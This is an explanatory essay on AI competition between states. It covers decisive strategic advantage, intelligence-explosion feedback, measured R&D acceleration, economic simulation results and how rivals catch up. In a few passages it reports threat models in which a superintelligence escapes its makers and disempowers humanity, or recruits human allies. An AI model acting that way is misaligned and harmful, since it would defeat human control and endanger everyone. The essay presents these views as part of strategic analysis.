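# Planning for AI competition without knowing whether the first mover gains a decisive advantage

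## What would a decisive first-mover advantage in AI be?

A first-mover advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) is any benefit a state gains from reaching a level of capability before its rivals. The benefit may be small or large, and may last weeks or decades. A decisive strategic advantage (or "decisive advantage") is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses to. Strategists disagree about whether the first state to build very advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage or just a head start, and a policy that is sensible in one case can be dangerous in the other.

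"Very advanced AI" usually means one of two things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at a human level. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says AGI might emerge gradually, with no single moment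 that anyone could observe.

### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". In Bostrom's account, a project with this advantage might refrain from using it, or might use it to set up a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world. Grace also points out that very capable AI need not give anybody a decisive advantage, because the world's AI systems could together outperform humanity while thousands of separate owners controlled them, as has happened with most technologies.

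The capabilities needed for a decisive advantage change over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might conquer nothing today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since several nuclear-armed states can wreck their rivals' cities, yet none dominates the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the holder must be able to get its way across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition specifies no duration, so a state with one year of unanswerable superiority could meet it without meeting the stricter one.

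A company that opens a new market gets an ordinary first-mover advantage, which includes a known brand, loyal customers and first pick of scarce resources. This helps the company but doesn't give it the power to keep competitors out, and sometimes they win. Amazon, for example, overtook earlier online bookshops.

The usual example of a decisive advantage is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, by a few hundred men under Cortés and a few hundred more under Pizarro. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors. Commenters in Grace's reading group objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. One of the commenters, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that an AI could recruit local allies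 too.

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 falls somewhere between the bookshop and the conquistadors. One member of the same group thought the United States could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The monopoly was a very large first-mover advantage, but we can only speculate about whether it was ever decisive. It is similarly uncertain whether a first mover's advantage in AI would be decisive.

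### A chain of four links

The claim that AI would hand the first mover a decisive advantage breaks into four links, and each of them can fail.

1. A small lead grows. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. Under those conditions a gap of a few months could become a gulf. The link fails if each round of improvement yields less than the last.
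2. Rivals do not catch up in time. They might do so through their own research, by copying or by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, hold that current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model.
3. The leader can convert its lead into power over others. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", for instance a capability for finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences. CNAS is more cautious: a state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, at a tolerable cost, and sometimes that could prove unworkable.
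4. The power lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a "durable lead assumption" beneath much American policy, the belief that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position. Rivals might recover, or the winning state might come apart from within.

The links also don't specify how big a lead has to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that a very advanced system would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI, but not over a rival whose AI was only slightly behind. Many arguments for racing conflate the two comparisons. In *The Race to What*, a commentary on Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's case for an American lead, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in a model would become military domination.

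Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest note for Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A superpower that already accounts for a large share of the world economy would need a much smaller jump, which is one reason the debate has shifted from lone projects to states.

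Now suppose that each link has a 70% chance of holding. The number is only an illustration. The chance that all four hold is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

A person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion improbable. This is a useful check on stories in which one plausible event follows another, but it is easy to misuse.

Multiplying the 70% figures is correct if each one is the probability that a link holds given that the earlier links have held. But people tend to judge each link on its own, and those estimates can be multiplied only if the links are independent. These links are not, because the speed at which AI improves itself affects all of them. A very fast intelligence explosion would widen the lead, leave rivals less time to respond and perhaps yield weapons that nobody had prepared for.

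A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, AI research greatly speeds up further AI research, and each link has a 95% chance of holding. In the slow world it does not, and each link has a 45% chance. Within each world the links are independent. Averaged over both worlds, each link still has a 70% chance of holding, but the whole chain now has about an 81% chance in the fast world and a 4% chance in the slow one, for an average of 43%. If the links always held or failed together, the chain would have a 70% chance.

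Success at one link can also make the next less likely. For example, a lead that visibly grows gives rivals a stronger motive to steal the model or sabotage the project. If each of four links has a 70% probability, the overall probability could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the links are related.

The total depends on how finely one divides the argument. If someone splits each link in two and still assigns 70% to each half out of habit, the eight links give about 6%. The chain also describes only one route to a decisive advantage. If Mitre's wonder weapon came early, a state with a modest lead might gain a decisive advantage without its lead growing. The breakdown works best as a list of places to look for evidence and is a poor way to calculate a probability.

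### Who expects what

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. One of them, the dominance doctrine, holds that AI will automate AI research, that the leader will then get too far ahead to catch, and that the resulting weapons will let it disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and keep them subdued. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest example of this camp. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a lead of months could be decisive and would prevail even against nuclear deterrents.

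Adherents of the extinction doctrine, among them the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, share most of these expectations about speed and power but disagree with the dominance camp about control. They expect a superintelligence to escape its makers, whoever those are, and to kill or permanently disempower humanity, so they think no one would win the race. The four links leave out the condition that a state benefits from a superintelligence only if the system obeys it.

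The third camp expects AI to be an ordinary, if very important, technology. Amadori and colleagues call this the replacement doctrine, because its proponents think AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the system of sovereign states or the basic structure of the economy. Their main example is Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. The camp is loose, with some members predicting mass unemployment and others predicting more jobs.

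AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops one version of this view in detail. It argues that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow because developers must turn models into products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Better models do not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the models. Rapid progress in the laboratory therefore does not refute the argument. Very fast adoption, or military power that needs little adoption, would be stronger evidence against it.

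The paper that divides opinion into these three camps has its own slant. All four of its authors give addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, or at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and the paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination. They admit that many experts hold views from more than one camp. Amodei appears in all three. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and has described a future in which AI transforms science while states and economies remain recognisable. CNAS fits none of the camps neatly, because its study assumes that AGI arrives but concludes that dominance would not automatically follow.

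### Choosing before the answer is known

A government cannot wait for the camps to settle their argument, because power plants, chip factories, alliances and methods for verifying a treaty all take years to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that on the shortest credible timelines, many useful preparations may not be ready in time. Amadori and colleagues fear that the goodwill needed for an agreement may be gone by the time the uncertainty is resolved.

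Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would generate them. An insurer with a century of flood records faces ordinary risk, because it can price a policy without knowing whether a given house will flood. AI strategists have no such records, and they disagree about how the world works as much as about any number. In a list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, the probability of human extinction from uncontrolled AI runs from 0% (LeCun) to more than 95% (Yudkowsky). Averaging those two estimates would produce a number that reflects neither man's view. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think their own position is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

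Preparing only for the most likely outcome is therefore a poor rule. A decisive advantage, at 24%, is not the most likely outcome, yet few governments would ignore a one-in-four chance of permanent subordination. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) concludes that, in general, a plan made under deep uncertainty has to cover the spread of forecasts as well as the most probable one. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND similarly recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

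Planning for AI competition is harder than most planning under uncertainty because a state's decision to race or hold back may affect whether the first mover gains a decisive advantage. Buying flood insurance, by contrast, doesn't change the chance of a flood. If one superpower races to build superintelligence, its rival may speed up as well and shrink the lead, or turn to theft, sabotage or even missile strikes, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect threatened states might. If both hold back, a small lead may never compound.

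The security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations, underlies this. A state arms to make itself safer. Its neighbours cannot be sure that the arms are for defence, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less secure. (The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated, has a similar shape.) The problem is worst when offensive and defensive preparations look alike and when attack has the advantage over defence. The first condition applies to AI, since the same data centre can serve medical research or the design of cyberweapons. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, so two governments can look at the same facts and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

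The US and China can each already find alarming material in the other's statements. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China risked a decline in power unless it overhauled its innovation system. Yet CNAS finds that AGI does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, China has not yet decided to race, and an American sprint might lead it to do so.

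## Can a small lead in AI grow into a large one?

A lead could widen by two routes. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. By the economic route, a state that puts good AI to work early earns more, spends the money on chips and data centres, and so improves its AI faster than a poorer rival can. Most of the evidence on the research route comes from figures that two American companies and an outside evaluator published in late 2026. The evidence for the economic route is mainly a mathematical model.

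### How a lead of months could become a large gap

People do most AI research at a computer. They think of a change to a model or to the way it learns, write the code, run an experiment and study the result. If AI can do this work, a company that improves its AI also gets better at research. It can then run as many copies of the improved AI as its chips allow and use them to improve the AI again.

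Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before because better AI helps to build it. Two projects follow this schedule, but one starts six months late. After a year, the leader has finished two generations and the follower one. After two years, the leader has finished seven and the follower four, and three months later the totals are ten and five. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader has completed five generations in the last six months. If each generation instead took 20% longer than the one before, because researchers had used up the easy improvements, a six-month lead would soon amount to less than one generation.

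Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He expected companies to run hundreds of millions of automated researchers, and thought they might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier rate. Aschenbrenner was extrapolating, since no AI could do a researcher's job at the time.

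Kokotajlo had made a more modest argument in the 2019 essay *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A soft takeoff is a gradual rise from today's AI to something far more capable. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, cites the essay for the claim that a decisive advantage could emerge even from gradual, continuous progress. The example of the two projects shows how this might work. Neither makes a sudden leap, but the gap in capability between them still becomes large while the lead stays the same length of time.

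### What could slow the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A lab whose AI proposed ten times as many ideas would still have the same chips to test them on. It could pick its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but at some point it would have to wait for results.

Another limit is work that AI does not speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR, some of whose colleagues disagree with him, considers the case where everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instantaneous coding would at most double the researcher's output. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with the help of its Mythos model. Under Kwa's assumption, most of that increase would not speed up research.

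Ideas also get harder to find, because the easy ones tend to be found first. Whether research takes off therefore depends on how much an improvement in AI adds to research output and how much harder the next improvement has become. In the example, generations get shorter if the first effect is larger and longer if the second is. Nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger, so measurements of actual labs are very useful.

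### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has taken the closest look so far. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

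Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up vary widely. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a good deal of research consists of deciding which questions to ask.

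METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

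Much of this is hard for an outsider to check because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate, because people disagree about what limits the loop.

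The shape of the acceleration is also open to argument. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate, though Mowshowitz explains that one could make that case from released models alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination fits the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A rival could match a one-off jump by taking the same step later. A steeper slope is better evidence of a loop, and on this reading the slope did steepen, though less than METR's headline suggests.

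### Why doubling progress takes so much help

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress. The calculation also gives a rough idea of how strong the limits are.

AI capability depends on the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

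Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important in a standard economic formula, so research output rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays fixed. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

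So researchers may be working ten times as fast to make progress only twice as fast. This could show how strong the limits are, or how much AI can already do despite them. Cotra leans towards the second reading and notes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also gives a reason for doubt, because with human staff growing at the old rate, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed.

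### OpenAI's sudden improvement

OpenAI has published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model that has completed the first and largest stage of training predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

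The bend in the curve may have come from OpenAI clearing a backlog of human research, rather than from AI researchers. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research all at once and used computing power that it had left idle. The bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. gw considers this the default hypothesis but does not claim that it is definitely right. A company can clear a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the curve should flatten again.

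Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Two rivals' models could therefore have equal losses and quite unequal capabilities, or the other way round.

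### Faster progress for everyone is not a growing gap

METR and OpenAI measured how fast particular companies were moving. A lead grows only if the leader moves faster than its rival, and both can speed up while the gap between them stays the same.

dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's index has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. In round numbers, suppose that progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and that the leader starts six months ahead, or 7.5 points at the earlier rate.

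If both sides speed up on the same day, perhaps because someone publishes a better training method, the gap stays at 7.5 points. The follower can now cover that distance in three months, so its delay has halved.

If each side speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to help, the leader speeds up first. The gap grows to 15 points over six months and then stops growing, unless even better AI brings another acceleration. An intelligence explosion would be a long series of such accelerations, and the leader would reach each one first.

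If only the leader ever speeds up, the gap grows by 15 points a year indefinitely. This can happen only if something keeps the follower from ever acquiring the same kind of AI.

The published figures do not show which of these is happening. METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is extending its lead, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other possible explanations from METR's assessment: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

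Earlier experience suggests that accelerations in AI progress spread between companies. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and frontier labs turned to reinforcement learning. The method spread beyond one company. Pretraining loss is also falling at more than one company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own curve, which slopes downwards like OpenAI's. Both companies are American, though, so we can learn little from their curves about the gap between countries.

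Anthropic explained its redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows things its competitors could use. If so, part of its lead consists of secrets, and that part will last until the secrets leak or others make the same discoveries.

### The economic route

Sytsma's study asks whether a lead could grow even if AI did not speed up AI research. It introduces the idea of a decisive economic advantage, a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

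- **Technology:** how good each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each economy uses it.
- **Hardware:** the chips, data centres and power available to run it.
- **Capital:** everything else that production needs, such as buildings and ordinary machinery.

The gaps in technology, deployment and capital together determine the gap in income. Each gap is a logarithm, so equal increases in a gap multiply the advantage by the same factor. Doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one, and doubling it again makes the advantage sixteenfold.

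The gaps affect one another. Better technology increases deployment by making AI worth using in more places, and deployment generates data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for hardware. Higher income also increases capital, and how quickly depends on how easily a country can invest. But each gap would normally shrink on its own, because followers imitate, technology spreads, and the leader runs out of new places to use its AI.

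When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on technology and deployment alone. After the initial head start has faded, the two gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β (beta) is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ (rho) is how strongly better technology expands deployment. Sytsma calls them cross-feedbacks. The letters a and b stand for the rates at which the two gaps decay on their own. A decay rate of 0.14, for instance, halves a gap in about five years.

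The technology gap grows if β × deployment gap is larger than a × technology gap. The deployment gap grows if ρ × technology gap is larger than b × deployment gap. For both to grow together, both inequalities must hold. Multiply them, and the gaps themselves cancel out, which leaves

β × ρ > a × b.

The lead keeps growing if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. The initial size of the lead affects how long the process takes, but not whether this condition holds.

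Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In the "development flywheel", both cross-feedbacks are 0.9 and both decay rates are 0.2. The gap widens because the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.81) is larger than the product of the decay rates (0.04). With unlimited hardware, the logarithm of the gap would eventually double about once a year, even though each gap by itself would shrink quite fast. In the "scaling wall", the cross-feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25. The product of the cross-feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the decay rates (0.0625), so the leader falls back towards parity.

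An intelligence explosion also fits this scheme. It makes *a* negative, so a technology gap widens on its own instead of decaying. The right-hand side of the test is then below zero, so any lead will grow, however weak the cross-feedbacks are.

### When hardware is scarce

Few countries could use AI throughout their economy without running short of chips or electricity. Once the leader runs short, its lead in deployment can be no larger than its lead in hardware, and any feedback has to depend on income, which buys the hardware needed for more deployment. That deployment improves the technology, which in turn raises income.

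If capital adjusts quickly and hardware is scarce, the test becomes

β × μ > a × (c − μ),

where μ (mu) measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and c is the rate at which a hardware gap decays. The flywheel passes again, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is more than 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02. But it turns much more slowly. By the same equations, the logarithm of the gap now takes about four and a half years to double.

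In the "stable gap" case, scarce hardware keeps the lead from running away. The cross-feedbacks are 0.2 and 0.4, and the decay rates are all 0.15. With plentiful hardware the lead would run away, because the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.08) is larger than the product of two decay rates (0.0225). With scarce hardware and a μ of 0.05, the corresponding figures are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead does not run away. In Sytsma's simulation, the leader stays ahead for 20 years without getting out of reach.

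Scarce hardware can thus protect the follower by slowing the feedback loop that widens the lead. But if the leader reinvests heavily enough, the follower cannot afford to keep up, and the scarcity protects the leader instead. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it.

The flywheel is an extreme case. In Sytsma's calibration, a μ of 0.1 means that an extra 10% of national income goes into AI infrastructure every year, a wartime level of effort. The cross-feedback values of 0.9 are near the top of ranges that Sytsma chose without any data. The case shows that economic feedback could be enough by itself, but leaves open whether it would be.

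### What 4,000 simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run, the leader gets an outside boost to its technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The resulting head start can be large. At the strongest setting, a 24-month boost leaves the leader about seven times ahead in a given dimension.

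The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years, as Sytsma reports them.

| Head start | Investment | Gap tends to close | Gap widens, income ratio below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
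| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

Between 20% and 24% of runs converge, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly affects how far apart the blocs end up. The share of runs in which the leader becomes a hundred times as rich as the follower rises from 38.8%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62.0%, with a 24-month head start and fast investment. To open a hundredfold gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

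The leader's advantage is much smaller in the middle group of runs. The gap is widening, so these runs count as cases of decisive economic advantage, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer. Larger differences between countries exist today.

These percentages are shares of parameter draws, not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The most important range is for the technology gap's effect on itself, which was drawn evenly from −0.30 (fast decay) to 0.50 (fast self-reinforcement). Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so the choice of range alone guaranteed that about 62% of the runs would diverge.

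Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. About 2,500 draws were self-reinforcing and 1,500 were not, so nearly 80% of the first group reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 5% or 6% of the second. The overall figure of about half averages these two very different rates, so it depends mostly on how many draws of each kind were included.

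Sytsma bases the top of the range on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two researchers on AI's economic effects, that software progress has been doubling AI's effective computing power about every six months. This is a growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up persists as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. Making progress four times as fast adds three times the current rate, so the extra growth is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

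METR's work at Anthropic is evidence about the speed-up in this formula. Replacing Sytsma's factor of four with Cotra's range of two to three gives a result between about 0.18 and 0.35, still well above zero. But METR did not measure what fraction of the speed-up stays with the leader, which the formula assumes is a quarter for simplicity. If the fraction were a tenth, the ceiling would be about 0.2, and only about four draws in ten would be self-reinforcing. If it were zero, the gap would not reinforce itself no matter how fast research went.

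There is even less evidence for the cross-feedbacks. Sytsma let β and ρ vary from zero to one because there is no historical evidence for either. Two random numbers from that range have an average product of 0.25, while the product of the two decay rates cannot exceed 0.30 × 0.36 ≈ 0.11. Most draws would therefore pass the simple flywheel test even without an intelligence explosion, and scarce hardware restrains many of them.

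Other assumptions also favour the leader. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits what more AI can add. Sytsma shows in an appendix that as long as people still matter to production, extra AI adds less and the feedbacks are weaker, although a runaway remains possible. The follower's rate of catching up is also fixed. If the follower caught up faster when the gap was larger, because it had more to copy, the gap could become very large but eventually stop growing.

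Sytsma also assumes that the AI stays under its owner's control, and leaves out alliances and political reactions. The model is no guide to whether a rich leader could coerce a nuclear-armed rival, and it is a poor guide to the fastest scenarios. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, whereas Aschenbrenner had in mind a period closer to one year.

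### What a follower could do, and when

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still avoid a hundredfold gap after falling well behind. The test introduces one of two policies when the leader becomes five times as rich as the follower, in runs that would otherwise end in such a gap.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and its reinvestment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and restrictions on vendors. Each comes in a weak, a medium and a strong version. These are the percentages of runs in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20:

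| Policy and type of run | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing technology | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Containment, self-reinforcing technology | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Denial, other runs | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, other runs | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

In runs where technology is self-reinforcing, a follower at this stage can do little. Even strong denial usually fails, and when it does, it delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Most of the available measures act on deployment and hardware, while the gap grows mainly through research. In runs without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial nearly always works, and even when it fails, it delays the gap by almost seven years. Containment does poorly in both sets of runs. The second set has only about 80 cases, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the overall difference between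 the two sets.

Starting denial before the leader is five times as rich improves the odds of preventing the extreme outcome. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeds in about 25% of runs if it starts early and 11.5% if it starts at the fivefold mark, and the success rate keeps falling as the gap grows. Without self-reinforcing technology, weak and medium denial also become less effective with delay, but strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

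Sytsma concludes from this that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The results support this better for an intelligence explosion than for slower, economic divergence. In the slower runs, moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark raises the success rate from 30% to 93%, so a late but forceful response still has a good chance. In an intelligence explosion, even an early start fails three times out of four.

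The simulations also assume that the follower can carry out these policies. Full-stack denial works by cutting off a richer rival's chips and slowing the growth of its infrastructure. A follower that makes none of the chips its rival needs, and has no influence over those who do, could not carry it out at any stage.

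## How quickly do rivals catch up?

Sytsma had to guess how much of a leader's speed-up would remain after rivals copied it. Recent models provide some evidence. The best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best public American ones by roughly two to ten months, depending on who measures and how. The most closely watched lead of 2026, in hacking, lasted a few weeks against another American company and five to seven months against everyone else.

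### Ways to close a gap

A follower can make the same discovery through its own research. This is easiest when a capability is a by-product of general progress, because then there is no particular secret to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees hacking ability increasingly emerging this way from improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Similarly, the hacking ability of the Chinese company Z.ai's model *GLM-5.3* grew faster than the company expected, though Z.ai had also given it cyber tasks to practise on. A shortage of chips slows this route most, since a follower needs them both to train models and to test ideas. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the chips and the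 data for a competitive frontier model (one among the best of its time).

Published research makes discovery easier by showing which ideas work, and even a product can provide a useful clue. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret, but rivals learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later and published much of its own method. Secrecy slows this kind of copying, but a leader that cuts its researchers off from their peers may also slow its own research.

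Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier. If many of those trained in China went home, they would take a lot of American know-how with them. High pay and easy visas help a leader keep its staff. The leader can also divide its secrets among teams so that nobody who leaves knows them all.

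Theft is the fastest way to catch up. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that present security could stop a determined state from stealing them. A leader could make theft harder by giving fewer people access to the weights and limiting how much data can leave the building. But a thief gets only the model that existed on the day of the theft, and still needs chips to run it.

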